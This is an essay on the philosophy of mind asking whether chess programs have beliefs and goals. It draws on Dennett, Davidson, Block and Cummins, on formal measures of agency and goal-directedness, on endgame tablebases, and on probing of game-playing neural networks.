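McCarthy's criteria count a thermostat as having beliefs, as he intended. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, a draft for a magazine, McCarthy (1983) compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. He argued that nobody would need numbers if every collection had one member, but that a theory of numbers would be worse if it left out the number one. A car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to ascribe any beliefs to it, so complexity is not what matters for him.

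Other people find it plainly wrong to say that a thermostat thinks. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to explain why in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), though he agreed with Dennett about most other things. His "unity condition" allows talk of beliefs and desires "only when they conceptually unify episodes which are otherwise disparate". A thermostat's episodes are already unified, because one mechanism always turns the same kind of input into the same kind of output.

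Bennett gives the example of an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical in the water. That one rule covers all of this behaviour, so we don't need a desire for food to explain it. Another animal might run, swim, climb or kill, depending on what it smells or hears. These situations share only the fact that the animal can get food in them, and its movements share only a tendency to get it. The idea of getting food therefore groups together facts that no single stimulus or movement does.

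A chess program passes if we compare it with the tentacled animal. The positions in which a capture allows mate share no arrangement of pieces, and the moves that avoid mate share no direction or type of piece. Only their relation to mate unites them. Although the search procedure is a single mechanism that fits on a page, Bennett was concerned with links between one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement, and a description of the search has to mention mate and material, the things the program supposedly cares about. Still, anyone who has read that page gains little from adding that the program wants to avoid mate. Bennett treated the condition as a matter of degree, and the plain program meets it less fully than a trained network whose workings nobody can summarise.

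His account also allows for mistaken beliefs. An animal may snap at a piece of bark that looks like a fly. If it also catches flies in other ways and ignores bark on all other occasions, Bennett would say it wrongly believes it is getting a fly. The program that searches three half-moves takes the knight here, and it also takes undefended knights when doing so wins a piece, so Bennett's method supports saying it wrongly believed the capture was safe.

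If past episodes form a group only by accident, the grouping gives no basis for predicting future ones. Bennett thought that either evolution or individual learning could give a reason to expect the pattern to continue. An animal's many food-getting habits belong together because they kept its ancestors alive, or because the animal learned them by getting food. AlphaZero fits the second description, since it learned from the results of its games. The plain program's designers chose its search for much the same reason that evolution kept the animal's habits.

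### An agent or a device?

Bennett's condition depends on judging what counts as one mechanism. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replaced this judgement with a calculation. They describe a system's behaviour in two ways. As a *device*, it follows a rule that links inputs to outputs. As an *agent*, it has a goal and usually takes the best available action towards it. Let Md be the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible devices, and Mg the same for many possible agents. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

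P(agent) = Mg / (Mg + Md).

Suppose a system takes ten steps on a grid that contains four balloons. It can move in four directions, and each balloon is a possible goal with weight 1/4. Every step happens to be the single best one for reaching the red balloon. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the rest. Since nobody knows ε, they average over all its values from 0 to 1. For the red balloon this gives

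∫₀¹ (1 − ε)¹⁰ dε = 1/11,

so Mg is at least 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, or about 0.023. It may be slightly higher, because the other goals can explain some of the steps.

A device on this grid reacts to its context, which consists of what is in front of it and which way it last moved. It has separate, unknown habits for each context, and the calculation averages over these too. A context that occurs n times, always followed by the same action, contributes a factor of

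3! n! / (n + 3)!.

If five contexts occur twice each, each contributes a factor of 1/10, so Md = 0.00001 and P(agent) is above 0.999. If the system meets the same context ten times, as it would when walking in a straight line across empty squares, Md = 1/286, or about 0.0035, and P(agent) is at least about 0.87. The device description does worse in the first case because it needs five separate habits to explain what one goal explains. This is close to a numerical version of Bennett's condition.

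Orseau and colleagues then tried six paths in their simulator. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a higher probability, and a difference of 7 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 1,100.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
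| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (probability 0.92) |

The system that changed balloons counted as an agent only when the calculation allowed agents to change goals. Without this allowance, the number for the agent description was 92.1, and the device description was preferred.

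They discussed game programs only informally. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network is clearly on the agent side. It plays well even without search, and a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

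Their formulas give a similar answer for the plain chess program. Nobody can compute the best chess moves, so we use a strong engine's moves instead. Suppose the program makes 40 moves with 35 legal choices each time, and agrees with the engine on only half of them. If no position repeats, treating the program as a device that reacts to whole positions gives each move a probability of 1/35, so Md = 35⁻⁴⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁶². Treating it as an agent whose single goal is winning gives Mg of roughly 10⁻⁴³. The agent description therefore fits better by a factor of more than 10¹⁸, even though the program often plays badly.

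That comparison is unfair to devices, since a device that never sees the same position twice can't learn anything. Orseau and colleagues also considered a mixture of all computable devices, in which a device whose description takes up ℓ bits has weight 2⁻ˡ. That mixture includes the program's own code. Suppose the code is 10,000 bits long. Its starting weight would be only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but it would predict every move exactly, while the agent description loses about 140 bits a game. The device description would therefore overtake the agent description after about 70 games.

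It would be strange if a program stopped being an agent because somebody had watched it for long enough. Dennett allowed both patterns to be real at once, but in this calculation the probabilities of agent and device must add up to one. Orseau and colleagues noted that under such a mixture, describing an agent as a device never adds more than a fixed amount to the length of the description. They suggested also penalizing devices for computing time, but this may make everything look like an agent, so they proposed a penalty for agents to compensate.

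### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, left out the device and asked how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the average over the system's behaviour of

log(probability of the action according to the goal) − log(1 / number of possible actions),

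added up over all its decisions. A goal alone doesn't yield probabilities, because a system may pursue it well or badly. So for each level of success, they take the model that is as random as possible while still reaching that level, and then they use the level that predicts the system best.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The score is the same kind of quantity as the 2.5 bits a move that the intentional stance might save a chess spectator, but it uses natural logarithms.

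MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero on their measure for any goal it can't affect. They also tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff, where wind sometimes blows the system off course. The score fell towards zero as they made the system's moves more random. It also fell as they made the target area larger and easier to reach, since success was then weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. But when they scored the system against whichever goal best fit its behaviour, the score stayed high despite the larger target, because the system always went to the nearest target squares and so seemed to want those in particular.

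The position with the undefended knight shows an odd feature of MEG. Twelve of Black's 17 legal moves avoid a forced mate. If the goal is to avoid mate, the program that plays a safe move scores log(17/12) = 0.35 on this one decision. The program that takes the knight scores higher, log(17/5) = 1.22, because a model of a player trying to get mated predicts its move quite well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score just as high for defeating a goal as for achieving it, and say that giving such scores a minus sign would fix this. Over many positions the oddity should mostly disappear, since even the weaker program usually avoids mate. If we instead measure the weaker program against the goal its programmers built in, the best material count three half-moves ahead, its capture gets the highest possible score, log 17 = 2.83.

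Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such scores measure only how well a model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese or to stop being hungry. The same question applies to a program, which could want to win, to win quickly or to win material. They also discuss a 2025 proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to estimate a system's capabilities first and then assess how fully it uses them for the goal. By that standard, a program that can search only three half-moves ahead may use its capabilities fully to avoid checkmate and still be checkmated.

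One approach is to look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and found that a classifier given a network's raw weights could not identify which task the network had learned. This is rather weak evidence against internal goals, because a goal that is hard to find in raw weights could still show up in the network's activity.

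Both calculations concern goals much more than beliefs. In the grid experiments, Orseau and colleagues worked out the best route from the true map, so they assumed that an agent would know where everything was. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) instead ascribe states that combine belief-like and desire-like features. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) tests whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with reading its states as beliefs and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs and a goal, without comparing competing predictions.

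### What the observer has to supply

There is still no agreed test for machine belief. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* still treated defining goals and beliefs precisely enough to measure an AI system as work to be done. The existing calculations are exact only once someone has made certain choices, which can determine the result.

Someone first has to list the candidate goals. The system that followed the walls counted as a device partly because Orseau and colleagues had listed reaching each of four balloons as goals, but not avoiding walls. A longer list can also lower the result. With 4,000 equally weighted goals instead of four, the result for the straight walk to the red balloon would fall from 0.87 to below 0.01 if the other goals explained next to nothing. MacDermott and colleagues can search through a large class of goals, but they still have to specify what the goals may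 be about. If a goal may concern the system's own actions, every system that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score, including a chess program that always plays the alphabetically first legal move.

The starting weights matter just as much. In the same straight walk, with the balloon on the right, giving a tenth of the devices' weight to the single rule "always move right" lowers the probability that the system is an agent from 0.87 to about 0.18. The system's behavior is the same under both sets of weights, and neither set is obviously correct.

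The observer also decides where the system begins and ends. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system, while *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) lists the boundary as one of four choices that any judgment about agency depends on. Stockfish's evaluation function looks like a device on its own, but together with the search it looks like an agent that wants to win the game. If the boundary also includes the volunteers who develop Stockfish, the system has been pursuing a higher rating for years and uses individual games to measure its progress.

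## Can a system have beliefs if all of them concern one game?

A spectator who believes that there is a knight on d4 also has beliefs about games, opponents, wood and things unrelated to chess. A chess program has none of these other beliefs. Some philosophers think it therefore has no beliefs at all, however well its moves fit the beliefs and goals we ascribe to it.

### The dog and the oak tree

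Donald Davidson argued for a view of this kind in *Rational Animals*, an essay in his 2001 collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. He used an example from Norman Malcolm, a fellow philosopher, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog misses this and barks up into the oak. Malcolm thought an onlooker would be right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak tree.

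Davidson asked what exactly the dog is supposed to believe. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and a person can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight. We have no idea how to tell these beliefs apart in a dog. We could try to avoid the problem by saying only that the dog believes, *of* that tree, that the cat went up it, but Davidson replied that the dog would still need some way of picking out the tree. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need soil and water, and burn. He gave no fixed list, but he saw no reason to call the dog's state a belief about a tree unless the dog had plenty of such beliefs.

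On this view, which philosophers call *holism* about belief, a belief's identity depends on its place among many others. Davidson thought these others must be largely true and consistent, and that having them requires desires and intentions too. He allowed for borderline cases, but thought nothing could have just one or two beliefs.

A chess program has more complete information about a knight than the dog has about a tree. A tree has many features that don't matter in a chase, but there is little more to a knight than how it moves and captures and how much losing it hurts a player's position. The program's instructions cover all of that. Its information about the knight on d4 is also connected to a lot of other information, such as which squares the knight attacks and what the material count would be without it.

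The program has little to match a player's other beliefs. A player knows that chess is a game, that people play it for fun or money, and that an opponent may be tired or careless. If having the concept of a knight requires knowing what a game is, the program has no beliefs about knights, but if knowing the moves is enough, it may have some. Davidson declines to give a fixed list of the beliefs a concept requires, so his view leaves this open.

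Davidson accepted that people successfully predict what animals will do by crediting them with beliefs, but he didn't think this showed that animals have any. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles may have no better explanation of a missile's movements than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes its course will do so. Davidson thought this person could be justified but would still be wrong, because the missile moves as it does only because people with that desire and those beliefs built it, and it lacks the potential for the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have.

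The point about the builders doesn't apply well to chess. A programmer wants the program to win but has no beliefs about a particular knight in a particular game, and AlphaZero's developers could not have found many of its moves themselves. The point about the range of behaviour applies fully, since a chess program only plays chess. This second point is also a direct objection to Dennett, who required only reliable and detailed prediction.

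### Surprise and the idea of a mistake

Davidson also argued that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. He is surprised only if he notices the contrast between his old belief and his new one, and comes to believe that the old one was false. Davidson claimed that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises like this. A believer must therefore have the idea of being right or wrong about a world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

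In *The Emergence of Thought*, from the same collection, he applied this to concepts. Mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes. But a creature has the concept of a cat only if it can make sense of the idea of mistaking something else for a cat. Murphy's course notes, *Donald Davidson*, add the example of a male wasp that mates with an orchid whose lip resembles a female wasp. A man fooled in this way would have a false belief, whereas the wasp "just does what it does". Bennett, by contrast, allowed that an animal that snaps at bark may wrongly believe it is catching a fly.

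The chess program that searches three half-moves ahead makes mistakes. It takes the undefended knight because it scores the resulting position as level. White then gives check on a8, and the program's next search finds the mate. The score drops from level to lost, but nothing in the program represents the earlier score as wrong. A programmer could easily make it compare the two scores and print "I am surprised", but few people would take this as evidence of surprise.

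AlphaZero's training comes closer, because it measures how wrong the network's predicted result was. But this happens during training, and the network that plays afterwards has no record of its earlier predictions. Davidson accepted that creatures without beliefs can learn and respond successfully to new situations, but he denied that this shows they understand the difference between what is believed and what is true.

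Davidson thought that only language could supply that understanding, because people who disagree must be thinking about the same thing and share the idea of truth. He admitted that he did not know how to prove this and offered an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground can tell in which direction an object lies but not how far away it is. Someone who can move can find the distance by triangulation, and Davidson thought two speakers get their idea of an objective world in a similar way.

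If this argument works, a chess program has no beliefs, and neither does a dog or a newborn baby. Davidson accepted that dogs have none. It seems more plausible that a dog can be wrong about where the cat went, and correct itself, without having any thoughts about its own beliefs.

### Recombining pieces and squares

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a different requirement in 1982, the *generality constraint*. Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. If someone could think that Anna is tall and that Ben is angry, but couldn't even wonder whether Anna is angry, we would doubt that they understood what anger is.

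The plain chess program easily passes this test for what it stores. It describes the board with 64 numbers, each of which can take any of 13 values, so if it can represent a white knight on d4 and a black rook on d8, it can also represent a black rook on d4 and a white knight on d8. It can represent 13⁶⁴ boards, or about 2 × 10⁷¹, but Shannon estimated that only about 10⁴³ positions are possible. Nearly all the boards it can represent could therefore never occur in a game, including many with several white kings.

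The result is different for "undefended", because the plain program has no entry for this property. It determines what happens after a capture by trying the move. A spectator who says the program believes the knight is undefended is therefore using a concept for which the program has no separate state, so the program cannot recombine that concept with other pieces.

Satisfying the constraint doesn't show much either. A theatre's booking system can put any customer in any seat, but nobody thinks it has beliefs about them. The constraint is at most a necessary condition for thinking with concepts.

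It also matters which thoughts the Generality Constraint requires someone to be able to form. *The Generality of Particular Thought* states the constraint in terms of "some reasonable range" of objects and properties, and defends a weaker version than Evans's. Clapp and Duhau (2011) warn in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* that philosophers have used the constraint for different purposes, and that problems arise when they don't specify which version they mean.

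This is a problem for a chess program, because a person who can think that the knight on d4 is white can also think that it is dusty or stolen, and the program can't. If the range includes every property that people can think about, the program fails the requirement. The version with a, b, F and G requires only new combinations of what the thinker can already think about, so knowing nothing about dust doesn't violate it. A system can meet it with very few concepts as long as it can combine them freely.

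### What the case for insect minds adds

Philosophers have had much the same argument about insects. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, distinguishes several versions of the constraint. He rejects some as poorly motivated and argues that the others support the view that invertebrates have concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues that what Carruthers wrote about honeybees in 2004 and 2006 fails to show that they satisfy the constraint. In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers says that minds come in degrees and kinds, and that many invertebrates seem to have beliefs, desires and plans basically like ours.

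Navigation provides some of the best evidence. A Tunisian desert ant tracks its position by combining the direction of each stretch of its path, which it gets from polarised sunlight, with an estimate of its length. If the ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, its nest is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away in a direction it has not yet walked. The ant's record of its position can be wrong and guides where the ant goes next, which makes the record look very much like a belief.

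A chess program's stored board does a similar job to the ant's record of its location. The board is more exact, and its parts are probably much easier to recombine. But the ant uses its own senses to work out where it is, while the program receives the board position as text. Someone who accepts that ants have beliefs can't deny that a chess program has them just because its abilities are limited, but could still object to how it gets its information.

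Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that an agent can act for its own reasons without having concepts it can use in every context. Such an agent may have only "islands of practical rationality". A chess program would have a single island, though a fairly large one. But Hurley requires the reasons to be reasons from the agent's own perspective, and it is debatable whether a chess program has a perspective.

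### Starting with one

Davidson thought there was a dramatic difference between having beliefs and having none, but Dennett disagreed. In *True Believers* he first allowed the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, then pointed out that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so at most it believes that something is too F or too G.

He then imagined improving the thermostat step by step, giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each improvement gives its internal states more functions and makes it harder to interpret them as being about something else. Dennett saw "no magic moment" when a simple device becomes a system that really represents the world, but he thought the differences of degree were so large that understanding a thermostat tells us very little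 about how a person works.

It is hard to place a chess program on this scale. It has far more possible states than a thermostat, and the rules of chess connect them in complicated ways. But most of Dennett's improvements add connections to the world, and a program that receives a line of text and returns a move has hardly more of these than a thermostat. (Whether its states are about chess at all may depend on such connections.)

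McCarthy thought even Dennett demanded too much. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a note written before the essay was published, he suggested that a system might have beliefs without having goals. He suspected that Dennett set strict criteria to convince behaviourists, who distrust talk of inner states. In an early version of his number comparison, he likened this to starting the number system with 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are useful.

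A program that tracks a game for spectators but never chooses a move might have beliefs in McCarthy's sense without having goals. Davidson would probably have denied this, because he thought beliefs affect behaviour only together with desires.

The comparison with numbers illustrates gradualism well but is a weak argument for it. A collection can have just one member, whereas Davidson denied that a creature can have just one belief. Still, he granted that we have words for mindless nature and words for thought but nothing suitable for what lies between them. Dennett and McCarthy used the words for thought for these in-between cases too. All three could agree on what a chess program does and still disagree about whether to call any of it believing.

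### What the main theories imply

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) asked whether *language agents*, which combine a language model with a written memory and a procedure for planning, have wellbeing. They surveyed theories of belief and desire and concluded that, on almost all the theories, such agents can have beliefs and desires. One agent they discuss, in a simulated town, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited all the residents and asked what they would like to do there.

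A chess program cannot do anything that varied, so the results may not apply to it. The table shows how the same theories apply to the plain program.

| Theory | What believing something requires | Does the plain program have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaving in a way that makes sense as rational, given the belief | Yes for Dennett, no for Davidson |
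| Representationalism | Having an internal state with the right content and causal powers | Probably, if its states have content |
| Wide dispositionalism | Having the right dispositions to act, think and have conscious experiences | Borderline at best |
| Psychofunctionalism | Having a state that works as belief does in an empirical theory of human thinking | Probably not |

Narrow dispositionalism fits the case of the mistyped knight well. The program that searches three half-moves still tries to capture on d4, although the real knight is on d5, where it blocks the rook and makes the move illegal. On this theory, the program believes the knight is on d4, because its choice makes sense only if the knight is there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that, on some versions of the theory, even a simple program trained by reward could have beliefs if it responds to changes in its environment in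 ways that promote its goals.

Representationalists, who are probably the majority of philosophers of mind, look for beliefs inside the system. Jerry Fodor required beliefs to be states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. The number the program stores for d4 can be right or wrong, and it affects the choice of move. The third condition is harder to judge. The program does what it calculates will serve its goal, as people often do, but it doesn't tell others what it believes or worry that it might be mistaken. So the range of a system's behaviour can matter even in theories that set no minimum number of beliefs.

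Wide dispositionalism leaves the most room for partial cases. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Eric Schwitzgebel counts a system as a borderline believer if it has some but not all of the dispositions typical of belief. An artificial system without consciousness could be a borderline believer if it had the right dispositions to act and think. The plain program has only a few of those dispositions, so it would be further from a clear case than a language agent.

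List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines beliefs as representations of what things are like. He defines desires as representations of a target state, or as rankings or utility assignments over possible states. The plain program stores the board and has a function that scores every position, so it fits these definitions almost exactly if its numbers count as representations. List mentions chess computers only as an example of AI with a narrow task, but he allows that agency can be "of a rich or narrow sort".

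List also discusses doubts about whether AI systems have beliefs. A language model may give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded, which suggests that it has no stable belief on the matter. This is hardly a problem for the plain program, which always chooses the same move when it receives the same line of text.

Another objection is that talk of beliefs is merely a useful way of describing a mechanism. List replies that we can describe both people and computers at several levels, and that if we need beliefs and goals to explain what a system does, this is evidence that it really has them. For the plain program the evidence is rather weak, because its instructions already explain every move and are easy to follow. The evidence is stronger for a trained network that nobody can explain in this way.

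### Which beliefs, exactly?

If we can't say exactly what a chess program believes, it doesn't follow that we should doubt it has beliefs. Davidson's oak tree argument makes this inference about a dog. He argues that because we can't say whether the dog's belief is about an oak or about the oldest tree in sight, we should doubt that it has a belief at all. But an ape that fishes for termites may have no concept of a termite, and we can still say of the insects in the mound that she believes they are there. Experiments can then show which differences between insects matter to her.

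In his note on Dennett, McCarthy warned against demanding too much precision, because he thought that words such as "belief" have meaning only within approximate theories. If we insist on a definition that works in every possible case, we have to improvise, and may wrongly conclude that the word is meaningless even in ordinary use.

The plain program's state is specific enough to represent a knight on d4 rather than a bishop, because with a bishop there the program would consider different replies for White. It is much less clear whether the program represents the knight as a piece in a game, or only as something that moves in a certain way and is worth three points. Beliefs about games and players would help settle this, so the program's narrowness makes it harder to say what it believes. Davidson's argument about surprise is a more serious objection, because if it is right, the program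 has no beliefs at all, and learning a hundred more games would not give it any.

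## Does it matter how the moves are produced, and what has been found inside?

Dennett credits a chess program with beliefs based on its moves, however it produces them. The best-known argument against views of this kind comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour just by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every series of sentences that people could type in that time and kept those in which one side's contributions make sense. The list is enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

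The machine could chat about anything as sensibly as Block's Aunt Bertha, on whom the programmers might model it, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine Block called *psychologism*. He claimed only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour isn't intelligent, and he accepted that Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours could be intelligent. He admitted that he couldn't say much about the "richness" that the machine's processing lacks.

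In one of his examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other, so the two are really playing each other while Jones looks like a genius. The program that passes its positions to a hidden grandmaster is similar, because its good moves are evidence of somebody else's thinking. Block's conversation machine works without a hidden person. Its programmers did all their thinking in advance and never see the questions.

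Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant roughly having thought or reason, but his argument extends fairly easily to belief. On one view he found plausible, to be intelligent is to have beliefs and desires that change in certain ways in response to one another and to the senses. As the conversation machine runs, only its place in the list changes.

### Perfect play by lookup

A chess version of Block's machine exists for positions with few pieces. An endgame *tablebase* lists every legal position with a given number of pieces and records whether perfect play leads to a win, a draw or a loss. To make one, a computer starts from all the positions in which Black is mated. It finds the positions from which White can reach one of these in a single move, then the positions in which every black move leads to one of those. It repeats these two steps until it finds no new positions.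 It does the same for White's losses, and the remaining positions are draws. A program can then play perfectly by looking up the position that each legal move leads to and choosing the move with the best result.

The position with the undefended knight has eleven pieces, too many for any existing tablebase. A smaller version has seven: a white king on g1, rook on a1 and knight on d4, against a black king on h8, rook on d8 and pawns on g7 and h7. If Black takes the knight, White again gives check on a8 and mates on d8. The tablebase lists the position after the capture as a win for White, so a lookup program won't take the knight if another move has a better entry. The program doesn't count material and has no depth limit. A spectator would say it knows about the mate, as they would of the program that searches four half-moves.

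| Positions | Number | Tablebase |
|---|---|---|
| Seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | Complete since 2018, 18.4 terabytes |
| Eight pieces, with at least one pair of opposing pawns | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | Online since 2025, about 69 terabytes |
| All with eight pieces | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | None |
| All legal positions | About 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | None |

The figures for seven pieces come from *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by Lichess, a free chess website. Its *Op1* describes the eight-piece tables, which cover positions where a white and a black pawn on the same file stand in each other's way. These make up 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that come up in real games. Lichess says full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon". The last row is Tromp's estimate from *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*. Tromp sampled two million random positions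 and, with helpers, determined whether a game could reach each one.

All of chess therefore has about 10³⁰ times as many positions as the seven-piece table, which needs only about a third of a bit per position. At the same rate, a table for the whole game would take up about 1.7 × 10⁴⁴ bits. Even at one bit per atom, storing it would require a cube of silicon about 150 kilometres on each side. Block's conversation machine would need far more storage, since by his rough count it must hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, more than there are particles in the universe.

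One reply to Block is that lookup can't scale, so nothing that behaves intelligently in real life will work like his machine. Block answered that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, because his opponents were defining intelligence. They could add to their definition that an intelligent system must produce its responses without an explosion in the resources it uses. But this puts a condition on what happens inside the system, which is what Block was arguing for. He also found the condition ambiguous. People may fail it too if it means avoiding the explosion altogether, and some version of his machine may pass if it means postponing the explosion for long enough.

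I would not expect a definition to survive Block's example, but the reply about scale is much better as a point about evidence.

No table can cover full chess, so a program that plays well from any ordinary position must be doing something other than looking positions up. The network Jenner and colleagues studied in the engine Leela has 109 million parameters, one for every 4 × 10³⁶ legal positions.

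Tablebases are also harder to dismiss than Block's machine, because a person chose every reply in his machine but nobody chose the moves in a tablebase. In one position with seven pieces, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture, and no programmer worked that out. Any thinking behind the lookup program's moves took place in the earlier computation, which applied the rules to find out where each move leads. When the program declines the knight, it reads one entry for each of its legal moves, and the entry for the capture doesn't include the reason the capture loses.

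*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the conversation machine's linguistic behaviour alone shows that it lacks intelligence. A seven-piece chess tablebase's play would likewise show that it lacks intelligence, since the program has nothing to look up when there is an eighth piece. But chess is a closed domain, so a table for the whole game would have an entry for every legal position, and no position could reveal the difference between that table and a perfect player who works out every move.

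Dennett's 1981 definition seems to count the full table as a believer, because the intentional stance would predict its moves as well as it predicts any other perfect player's. Anyone who finds this absurd has to agree with Block that it matters how a program produces its moves.

### The queen that came out early

Sometimes a useful description of a program corresponds to nothing the program stores. Dennett reported a conversation in which the designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. But the program contained nothing like the sentence "I should get my queen out early". Dennett took this to show that a belief can be a feature of the whole process without being an item in it.

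Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quoted this story and suggested how such a program might work. It might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other piece has an acceptable move. If its scoring rewards aggression, few early moves will be acceptable, because aggression is hard to achieve in the opening, and the program will turn to the queen too soon. It has then in effect decided that only a queen move will do, although it has no goal of moving the queen early.

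Or the program may bring its queen out partly because of how opponents play. Suppose it has some poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents respond so that only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins compared this to directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". They lead to his house, but nobody could work out his address from them without a map or walking the route. In this case he thought it misleading to say that the program thinks anything about its queen, since bringing the queen out is really the opponent's goal.

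The difference also affects predictions. A program with the scoring fault will bring its queen out against almost anyone, whereas a program with the poor tactics may not do so against a beginner. The designer's remark describes both programs equally well when they play strong opponents, so a spectator who wants to predict how one will play against a beginner has to examine how it chooses moves or watch it play some beginners.

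Cummins denied that a program believes it should deploy its queen early, even if it contains the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen." He thought the programmer has that belief. The program executes the rule, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled, but doesn't represent the rule to itself. It does represent the positions of the pieces, because it creates a record of them and can use that record as a premise in its reasoning. Cummins held that a system must be able to use a belief as a premise and must also be able to assess it in the light of evidence.

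The plain chess program's record of a knight on d4 meets this standard fairly well. The search uses the record to work out what each side can do, and the next line of input replaces it, although the program never weighs any evidence. The program also acts on a preference for material and a depth limit, but it has no record of either that it could reason about or revise, so Cummins would not call them beliefs.

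His standard seems too strict for people, who believe many things they have never put into words. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from *dispositional* ones, which are usually inactive. He suggests that a neural network's activity would encode the occurrent attitudes and its weights the dispositional ones. A belief in bringing the queen out early could then be dispositional. But a person who tacitly held that belief could notice it after a few bad games and change their mind. None of the programs Cummins described could do so, so the designer's remark looks more like a good summary of how the program plays than a report of what it believes.

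### Reading a board from a network

A programmer can simply look up what the plain program stores for d4. A trained network has no entry with that label, only layers of numbers that change from position to position. To find out whether these numbers carry a certain fact, researchers train a *probe*, a simple model that reads the fact off the network's internal activity. A common type takes the activity **h** at one layer and calculates

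P(fact) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + b)).

Researchers train the weights **w** and the number b on positions for which they already know the answer, then count how often the probe is right about new positions. A probe resembles McCarthy's belief predicate for a single sentence, except that researchers fit it to data instead of writing it by hand.

Researchers have used probes on several game-playing networks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) traces this work on chess back to McGrath and colleagues, who probed for concepts in 2022. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, a board game with black and white tiles, and then probed it for the state of the board. A probe could detect from the network's activity whether there was a black tile on e4.

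This shows that the activity carries information about the tile, but not that the network uses it. The plain program that searches three half-moves illustrates the difference. Suppose someone trains a very complicated probe on the program's 64 stored numbers to detect whether taking the knight allows mate. Those numbers determine the answer, so a powerful enough probe could learn to give it correctly. The program would still take the knight. The probe itself would have computed the mate, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

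A simple probe can mislead as well. Imagine an engine that keeps a second copy of the board only for the screen display. A probe could read this copy perfectly, even though the copy has no effect on the moves. To find out whether an internal state affects the moves, researchers need an *intervention*, which means changing the network's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In this engine, deleting the knight from the display copy would leave play unchanged, but deleting it from the board that the search uses would stop the engine from considering the capture.

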